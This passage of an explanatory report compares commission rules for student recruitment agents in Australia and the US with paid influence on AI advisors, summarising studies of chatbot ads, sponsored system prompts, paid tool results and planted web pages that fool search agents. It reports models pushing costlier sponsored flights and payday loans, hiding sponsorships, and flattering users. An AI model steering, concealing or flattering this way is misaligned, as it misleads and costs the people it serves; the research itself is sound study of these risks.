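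The exceptions depend on what the student has finished and what the visa covers. Suppose a student's visa covers an English course at one college followed by a law degree at University B. Both providers may pay the agent who recruited the student. If the student moves to University C after six months of the law degree, C can't pay the agent, even if the new course has the same name. But C may pay if the student completes the degree at B before enrolling at C for a master's. The department allows no exception for compassionate cases, or for students whose college fails to deliver their course.

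Students can still transfer, normally after the first six months of their main course, and agents can still help them. The ban applies only to providers. They must take reasonable steps to find out whether an applicant has already started studying elsewhere, and they risk regulatory action or penalties if they pay a banned commission.

The official figures for the ban's benefits provide almost no evidence about whether it would improve advice. The government's analysts estimated a net gain of A$30.4 million over ten years, though another passage of the same document gives A$26.7 million. The entire measured benefit, A$122.2 million, is commission that providers would no longer pay. The analysts put no value on better choices by students, but they counted A$26.4 million in costs to students, including fees for agents' help. They counted agents' losses only as lost profit, and only for agents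 based in Australia, which makes the estimated net gain larger than if they had counted all the lost income.

The result also depends on how many of the students who give up on transferring leave Australia. The analysts assumed 10%. If all of them left, which the analysts considered extreme and unlikely, the ban would have a net cost of A$172.6 million. The case for the ban rests much more on the argument about incentives than on these estimates.

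That argument is strongest for agents who deliberately place a student badly to collect a second commission later. The ban removes the second payment but doesn't apply to commissions on first enrolments from abroad, so an agent advising a student overseas can still earn more by recommending B over A.

### The US ban on incentive pay

The United States has a much broader ban. To take part in federal student-aid programmes, a university must sign an agreement with the Department of Education. Under Section 487(a)(20) of the Higher Education Act, that agreement bars the university from paying any "commission, bonus, or other incentive payment" that depends "directly or indirectly" on success in enrolling students or securing financial aid for them. The ban covers payments to anyone who recruits students, handles admissions or decides who gets aid, whether they are university staff or outside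 agents. The department can fine universities that break the rule, or end their access to federal aid.

The same paragraph makes an exception for "foreign students residing in foreign countries" who are not eligible for federal student aid. A student must meet every part of that description. An American university may pay an agent commission for recruiting an Indian student who lives in Mumbai, but not for recruiting an American who lives there, because Americans can normally get federal aid. As the law is worded, the university also may not pay commission for an Indian student who already lives in Boston.

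The exception makes sense if the rule is meant to protect public money, since enrolling a student who can't receive federal aid puts none of that aid at risk. It is harder to justify if the rule is meant to protect students, because someone choosing an American university from Mumbai probably knows less about the options than someone in Boston and may depend more on the agent.

Both countries thus let agents earn commission on the students who are furthest from the universities and least able to visit them. The agent in the invented example, advising a student abroad, could collect B's 4,500 under either country's law.

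### Workarounds and early results

The most obvious way for agents to replace a banned commission is to charge the student. Australia still allows this, according to Study Australia's *New rules on agent commissions for onshore student transfers* (2026). The government's analysts assumed a fee of A$255 per transfer, half their estimate of the average commission. Two universities in Adelaide warned that agents might pass the cost of the ban on to students. Other critics feared that students who paid agents directly would lose the protection of international education laws.

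A fixed fee gives the agent no reason to prefer one new college over another, but an agent who is paid only when the student moves still has a reason to recommend moving. The student can at least see the price and decide whether the help is worth it.

Providers could also reward agents indirectly. A college might pay an agent more for new students from abroad if the agent secretly agrees to bring it transfer students for free. The legal definition is broad enough to cover such a deal because it includes any benefit connected with recruitment, but the regulator would see only a higher total, so the connection would be hard to prove. The analysts expected some agents to keep handling transfers unpaid to maintain their relationships with providers, and these honest agents would look much like those with secret deals.

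A college could also avoid Australia's ban on transfer commissions by hiring a recruiter permanently and paying a bonus for each transfer, since permanent staff don't count as agents there. The US rule doesn't have this gap for the students it covers.

Students normally can't transfer during their first six months, but some Australian providers got round this rule by enrolling them in a second course alongside the original one. In August 2023, the department removed the database function that allowed this. The commission ban explicitly covers second enrolments of this kind.

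There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures has improved advice. In the UK, nearly half of the institutions polled at a conference session were reviewing all their agent contracts because of the AQF pledge, according to BUILA's *AQF pledge has helped shine a light on sub-agency use, say stakeholders*. This suggests effort, but the people polled were interested enough to attend the session, and a review may not change what agents tell students.

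The Australian ban had applied for only eight months by December 2026. The department plans to judge it by transfer rates, completion rates and feedback from the sector. Completion rates will take years to show any effect because most degrees take years to finish. Transfer rates will change sooner, but the first figures could be misleading. Providers and agents had about ten weeks between the change to the code and the cut-off date, and any agent with a student thinking of moving had good reason to get the student accepted before the end of March. A drop in transfers from April could therefore mean only that some had happened early.

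## How payment enters an AI's advice and what models do with it

Payment can reach an AI model's advice by several routes, which differ in who knows about the payment and what the user can see.

### Advertisements beside the answer

Payment is easiest to notice when it takes the form of an advertisement next to the answer. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

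According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI also doesn't show ads on accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on the age on record and, where it can, a prediction of the user's age. Younger high-school students therefore shouldn't see ads, but their parents and adult applicants on free accounts may. The ads appear below ChatGPT's response, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. A student who asks about two universities might see an ad for a third.

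In ChatGPT, the conversation determines which ads are candidates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to look up ads that might fit, and a language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and nominates candidates. The model takes several turns into account, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

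The candidates then compete in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) summarises how it works from OpenAI's documentation. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. Relevance counts as well as the bid, and the winner pays a price based on the next-best bid. These payments give OpenAI a weaker incentive than a commission gives an education agent, because if a university pays per click, OpenAI earns the same whether the student enrols or closes the page a minute later.

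OpenAI promises what it calls "answer independence". Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that ads are always labelled and visually separate. The conversation is still supposed to affect the ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

Outsiders have checked part of this promise. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) cite the only audit of a deployed chatbot's ads that they knew of, which found that ChatGPT did keep its ads below the response and separate from the text. It is much harder to find out whether the response would have been the same if OpenAI sold no advertising.

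OpenAI is also bringing ads closer to the conversation. In October 2026 it introduced larger visual ads, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing ads while users wait for a reply. A bigger change is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. If a university sponsored an agent, a student could ask ChatGPT to compare that university's offer with another, click an ad, and carry on in much the same style with an agent the university was paying for, though the ad would be labelled.

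Google can place ads even closer to the answer. Ads from existing search and shopping campaigns can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. According to Qiu and Mei's summary, Google says its usual auction systems rank these ads. Microsoft puts ads below its Copilot chatbot's answers, but introduces each with an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation.

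Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctions space within the generated text, but researchers are working on ways to use that space. *PILA* (2026), for example, presents a method for inserting an ad into a model's answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues asked people to compare answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. People tended to like the answers less when the ad was in the most visible positions.

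### Fees, instructions and catalogues

An operator can also take a fee when a user follows a recommendation. Daydream, an AI shopping service, receives a 20% commission, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). The operator and the seller know about the fee, but the user may see only an ordinary recommendation with a link.

The model may have no information about the fee. Some services add a commission code to a link after their software has chosen the product, so the fee can't have affected that choice. But the operator can see which recommendations earn money, and so has a reason to adjust the system to produce more of them.

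The simplest adjustment is for the operator to instruct the model, in the system prompt, to favour partner universities. The partners probably know about this instruction, but the model's developer may not, and the user sees only the recommendation.

An operator can get much the same result without instructing the model to favour anyone, by giving it a catalogue of paying partners only. Suppose University A, the better match in the earlier example, paid no commission and so was missing from the catalogue. The advisor would recommend University B, and could truthfully call it the best match among the universities it had searched. A more honest model would give the same answer. The student could discover the gap by asking about University A, but only if they had heard of it.

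A milder version lists everyone but puts partners first. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI agents in shopping environments, includes platforms whose default order favours certain products, although the agent can re-sort the list. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that AI shopping agents, like human shoppers, were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller for the agents. Even an agent that reads the whole list won't see products the platform has left out.

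Students have particular reason to ask which universities are in an AI advisor's catalogue, because some of these advisors come from companies that do business with universities or place students in them. CollegeVine, which makes the AI advisor Ivy, also supplies chatbots to colleges, and the founder of EduNavigatorX.ai also founded an education agency. Neither connection shows that these products steer anyone. To judge them, a student would need to know whether universities pay for the resulting enrolments and whether the advisor can recommend a university that pays nothing.

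### Paid tool results and planted web pages

Some paid content reaches an AI advisor through tools outside the operator's system, such as a course search or a price comparison. When the advisor calls one of these tools, the output becomes part of the text the model works from. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Of the 101,363 open servers they reached, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. The practice was still rare, though the survey could not cover servers that require a login.

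When tools did return ads, the model had little to identify them by. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, which included the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. The destination was hidden in about two-thirds of the links. The tools also returned substantially different ads when the researchers kept the topic of a query but changed its purpose, for instance by adding an intention to buy.

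The tool's owner had inserted at least half of the ads the researchers tried to trace, and most of the rest had no identifiable source. The company running the AI advisor may not know about these payments. The user sees only what the model passes on, and even when an ad is clearly labelled, the model can leave the label out of its answer.

A sponsor can also influence an advisor without paying anyone who runs it, by publishing web pages designed for AI systems to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Only the publisher needs to know about it. If the advisor shows its sources, the user may see links to those pages, which makes the recommendation look better supported.

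In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version with fabricated evidence. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced the top search results with planted pages. The models endorsed the planted product in 13.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

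Sources that seemed to confirm each other were the most effective. A single page posing as an authority worked in 14.2% of cases on average. When the researchers added a review that cited the fake authority and a forum post that cited both, the rate rose to 37.2%. A student could be misled in the same way if a ranking site, a news article and a forum thread praised a college, and all three originated with its marketing department. The experiment assumed that the sponsor's pages were already at the top of the search results, so an ordinary marketing page would succeed less often.

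### What models do with a sponsorship instruction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied system prompt instructions in much more detail. They identified seven situations in which the interests of a user and a company conflict. They based these on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. In each situation, the option that benefits the company breaks at least one principle.

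| Situation | What would benefit the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap flight competes with an expensive sponsored one | Recommending the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user has already chosen an unsponsored flight | Bringing up the sponsored flight | 31% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and condition |
| The model describes both flights | Lying about them or using flowery language | No factual errors found; favourable framing in 0% to 97% of responses |
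| Sponsorship might put the user off | Not mentioning it | Left out in 65% of cases on average |
| The sponsored flight has a flaw, its price | Not mentioning the price | Left out in 21% of cases on average |
| The model can do a task itself | Sending the user to a sponsored service | All ten models did the task, but seven also advertised the service |
| The sponsored service is probably harmful | Recommending it anyway | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

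(The figures for framing and omissions count only responses that mentioned the sponsored flight.)

For the first five situations, the model acted as a travel assistant on a flight-booking website. It had two flights to choose from for a customer who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsored one was on average more than twice as expensive. The flights were otherwise similar, and the researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial. In the first version of the system prompt, they asked the model to "prioritize displaying" sponsors' flights but did not require it to recommend them.

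The model also received information about the customer, who might be a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer group and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Claude's figure averages its results with and without extended thinking. It never recommended the expensive flight to either group when it used extended thinking, which implies that it did so about 56% of the time without it.

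Well-off customers fared worse than disadvantaged ones. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to disadvantaged customers 49% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 65% and 8%. Wealth may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups also had different reasons to travel. Most of the well-off customers wanted a holiday, a concert or a visit to friends, while the disadvantaged ones had to deal with an urgent problem at home or at work.

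In a second experiment, the customer had already picked the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice in over 90% of cases. Because the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost far more, an impartial assistant would have done so at most half the time.

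Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the customer's choice, but when it mentioned that flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, which may be too strong because nobody had told the models to hide or reveal the sponsorship. The customer is still just as uninformed as if the omission were deliberate.

The last two situations are closer to students' lives. In one, the model was a study assistant solving a maths problem, and its sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Grok 4.1 Fast advertised one of them in 47% of its responses, even though it had solved the problem, while GPT-5.1 never advertised any. In the other, users had run out of money and asked what to do. They needed rent, a laptop for school or insulin for a younger brother. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer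 short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini always recommended them when it answered without reasoning first.

### How price, wealth and commission affect the choice

To find out what made a model favour the sponsor, Wu and colleagues ran a further version of the first experiment. They told the model how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website would earn 1%, 10% or 20% of the sponsored ticket's price. They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

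P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c_nsp − c_sp)/w + γ r c_sp)

The sponsored flight costs c_sp, the other flight costs c_nsp, the customer's wealth is w and the commission rate is r.

- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers come close to 100%.
- α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight.
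- (c_nsp − c_sp)/w is the customer's loss as a share of their wealth. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, this is −0.25 for someone with $3,000 and −0.005 for someone with $150,000. The larger β is, the more a heavy loss discourages the model from recommending the sponsored flight.
- r c_sp is the commission in dollars, which for the same ticket is $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%. The larger γ is, the more a high commission encourages the model.

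The researchers assume that the value of the trip and the website's basic profit are the same for both flights, so neither appears in the formula.

The customer's loss is a fraction and the commission can be hundreds of dollars, so β and γ would not be comparable in the original formula. The study's appendix therefore divides each quantity by its standard deviation. Each coefficient then shows how much the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't) change when its quantity changes by one standard deviation.

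The published values of α, however, appear to be probabilities. The appendix calls them probabilities for a simpler version of the formula, and the values for the full version all lie between 0 and 1. The α values have to be converted to log-odds before they go into the formula.

For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, α is 0.33, β is 0.81 and γ is 0.35. Suppose α is the model's probability of recommending the sponsored flight when the customer's loss and the commission are both average. That probability corresponds to log-odds of −0.71. Raising the commission by one standard deviation brings the log-odds to −0.36, or a 41% chance. Making the customer's loss one standard deviation larger instead brings them to −1.52, or 18%. GPT-5.1 therefore responded more than twice as strongly to the customer's finances as to the company's commission.

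Most of the models with reasoning showed the same pattern, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a high baseline can outweigh any consideration of the customer's interests. The α of Grok 4.1 Fast rounds to 1.00, so it recommended the sponsored flight almost regardless of the numbers. On average, the models recommended the expensive ticket 21% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when they could afford neither.

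The formula also fits many of the models poorly, and some of its coefficients mean little. Grok 3 without reasoning has a γ of 229, probably because it chose the sponsored flight so consistently that there was hardly any variation to explain, not because it put an extraordinary weight on commissions.

### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since released successors to the models in the flight study, so its percentages are out of date for current chatbots. Bayer's replication in *Just Ask for a Table* used mostly open-weight models.

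Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested a newer model, gpt-6-sol, on a less obvious form of steering. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about two products. A separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsorship, then chose between them based on the shopper's answer.

An advisor can steer a student with a question even if the student answers it truthfully. Suppose the advisor is meant to promote a private university with a good job-placement rate and high fees. It asks, "Which matters more to you, job placement or sports facilities?" The student says job placement, and the advisor recommends the private university. A student who mainly wants to avoid debt could give the same answer, because the advisor never asked about cost.

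When Li told gpt-6-sol only that the platform would benefit from one of the products and that it should remain helpful, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases, the same share as after neutral questions. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 of the resulting recommendations and found them all consistent with the shopper's answer. The test was small and artificial, and it measured which question the model chose, so the mild instruction's lack of effect doesn't show that newer models would resist the instruction in the flight study.

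Another September 2026 paper, Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, looked at the role that the system prompt gives the model. AI agents are normally less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored". According to Pouryousef and colleagues, Wadi and Ma found that this effect weakens when the agent is told in the system prompt that it works for a booking platform. An operator might therefore make a model more likely to choose sponsored options without asking it to favour them.

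None of these tests repeats the flight experiment on the newest models, so it is unclear whether those models would recommend the sponsored flight more or less often than earlier ones.

### The objection that models only follow instructions

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argued that the models in the flight study had simply followed instructions, that this is good for safety, and that the test was no evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini were steering users. It added that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline.

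The study shows how models would behave if an operator gave them the instructions that the researchers wrote. The blog is right that the study doesn't show steering in deployed products, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

The argument that models may prefer better airlines is weaker. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the more desirable airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the sponsored one, and a preference for quality can't explain why a model would keep choosing the sponsor.

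Obedience explains only part of the results. The original prompt included an instruction to prioritise displaying certain flights, and with that kind of instruction one model recommended the expensive flight three times as often as another. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. The prompt about payday lenders limited promotion to cases where the model believed it "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have followed it fully without recommending a payday loan to anyone.

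One of the alternative prompts was more demanding and told the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" sponsors' flights. A model that complied was doing what its operator wanted, so most of the blame belongs to the operator. But the customer still pays about $750 more for a similar flight. Similarly, a student whose counsellor recommends University B in good faith because the agency's owner ordered it is no better off than one whose counsellor did it for the money.

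Developers have some responsibility too, because they influence how readily a model goes along with an operator at the user's expense. Claude 4.5 Opus received the same instruction about payday lenders as the other nine models but almost never recommended them, so the instruction alone was not enough to make every model do so.

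## Why AI advisors flatter and what flattery does to decisions

In the flight experiment, models recommended an expensive ticket because the operator's instructions promoted it. Chatbots flatter because flattery wins users' approval, even though nobody pays for the recommendation. That approval shapes their behavior mostly during training, before the user opens the chat.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

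Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then on examples of good answers. Flattery arises mainly in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. The bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely people are to pick the higher-scoring one. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

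If raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, agreement scores well and the chatbot learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how strong this effect can become. Take a simplified case in which every answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief gets one score, and every answer that corrects it gets another. Their result then reduces to:

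odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(βΔ)

Here Δ is how much higher agreement scores than correction, and β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which makes Δ about 0.2, and the model agreed with 40% of mistaken users before this stage. With the same rater preference, the model ends up agreeing with 45% of them if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 83% if β is 10.

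Training changes a confident model much less. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the strongest training in this example raises that to 7%. This is reassuring for factual questions such as the capital of France, but less so for the choice between two universities, where a well-informed model has good reason to start near the middle. The mathematics deals with false beliefs, but the same thing should happen with matters of judgement if raters like answers that support their own side. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a penalty that a developer could subtract from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from making sycophancy worse.

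It is less certain than it once seemed that raters prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. In existing data on human preferences, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human choices. Crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points among choices by annotators in five countries. Much of this preference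 was for answers that agreed with users who were right.

The exceptions matter for advice, though. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while the five-country annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users picking the answer they liked, and companies collect much of their feedback the same way.

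The same researchers, working at Meta, identified two further sources of flattery. The first is that developers increasingly use AI judges instead of human raters, and a judge told to reward "supportiveness" or "empathy" may reward agreement. Training a small model on such instructions made it agree inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than training it on instructions that played those values down. The second source, personal information, had a larger effect. Inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A student who has confided in one chatbot for months may therefore hear more agreement than a stranger who asks it the same question.

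### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users while also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The ChatGPT update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said each change, including better use of memory, may have contributed, so the role of the ratings is unproven.

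User approval then influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and followed the users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

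A company that tests two versions of a model and keeps the one people like will tend to select the more flattering one, even if nobody rates individual answers, so a better reward model would not have fixed the launch decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people regret within weeks, but less with advice on choosing a degree, where the results take years to appear.

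### Approval as payment

Unlike an education agent on commission, a flattering chatbot recommends whichever university each student already leans toward, so a researcher who counted its recommendations across all students would see no unusual pattern. No contract or invoice records the influence, and the company can truthfully say that nobody pays for its recommendations. The company may still profit, because people who enjoy the conversations come back and some of them subscribe or see ads, but its earnings don't depend on which university they choose.

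Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people flatter for a purpose and take the initiative, for example by steering the conversation towards subjects that invite praise. AI systems, by contrast, mostly react to a view the user has already expressed. If so, a student can get a more balanced answer by asking for a comparison of the options without naming a favourite, unless the chatbot already has that information from earlier conversations. AI flattery also happens in private, so no bystander is there to notice if it is excessive.

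### Measuring flattery when no answer is correct

Factual sycophancy means giving way on a claim that someone can check. For example, a chatbot correctly says an application is due in January, the student insists it is due in March, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. A tester needs only the right date to catch this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, or affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it is both disagreeing with the user and flattering them. Because there is no standard correct reply to such a message, the researchers compared models with people.

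Researchers gave 11 models general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They calculated each model's action endorsement rate, the share of its answers that affirmed what the user had done or planned, excluding answers that did not clearly affirm or decline to affirm it. On general advice, human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time. The Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases.

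The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47). If so, it is a gap in percentage points, and the models' rate on general advice would be about 87%. The rate excludes answers that took no clear side, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 answers to general questions counted.

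Reddit is also a harsh standard because its users are expected to be argumentative, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used judgements from online crowdworkers instead. Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having AI and human advisors hold live conversations about the same decision. The AI still affirmed the person's plan more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for the humans.

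Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead first judged whether the user deserved agreement. Their AI grader labels each claim, for example as valid, contested or unverifiable, and then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, so praise for a sound plan doesn't count as sycophancy. The grader matched the researchers' own majority verdict on 92% of 299 examples. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide whether a plan is sound, which people disagree about when they choose a degree.

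In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) avoided that judgement by asking a chatbot each question with opposite leanings and counting the arguments it raised on each side. An auditor can use a similar comparison to calculate a leaning effect, the change in how often a chatbot endorses a plan when the user favours it.

### Quarrels and close relationships

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other did not.

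In the live conversations, participants with the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those with a flattering AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with a critical one.

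Participants rated the flattering advisor's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated use. The researchers assigned about 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery could cause harm.

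At the end of the study, participants with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for participants with the neutral AI. Those with the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. The effects were small, but they appeared within three weeks. They could also make other bad advice more harmful, because friends and family are the people most likely to notice it.

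The flattering AI left participants no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it did not reduce their intellectual humility. But participants reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

### Choices with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery changes what people do. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. Most of the tasks involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

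The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, users who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without a chatbot the two sides were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. If users had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, the two sides should have moved further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected them to.

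The most likely reason is that the chatbot also gave people information. About 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, users made smaller errors after the chat, and choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts. Users may also expect some flattery and discount it, which would explain why choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. The chatbot seemed to make choices diverge in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

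Instructing the chatbot to flatter more removed the benefit. It became 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and people who talked to it chose much as they would have alone. They also found it slightly less useful than the ordinary version. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI and found that 54.6% preferred the flattering one to a neutral and a challenging one. The two results seem to conflict, but Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery on top of the usual amount, so people may like about as much as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them gave more support than opposition, with no upward trend since 2024.

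Maier and colleagues also found no change in behaviour. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. They found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were not statistically significant.

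This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's figures are compatible with AI advice cutting donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1. Flattery could also make everyone surer of their original plan without changing the average donation, if the AI told generous people to be generous and cautious people to be cautious.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ most in what they compared the flattering AI with.

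| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of the flattering AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical AI | Willingness to repair a conflict | 10% to 28% lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI | Satisfaction with social life | 0.19 points lower out of 7 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, added flattery | No AI | Choices in 30 tasks | No significant change |
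| Maier and colleagues | A human advisor or none | Charity donations | No significant change |

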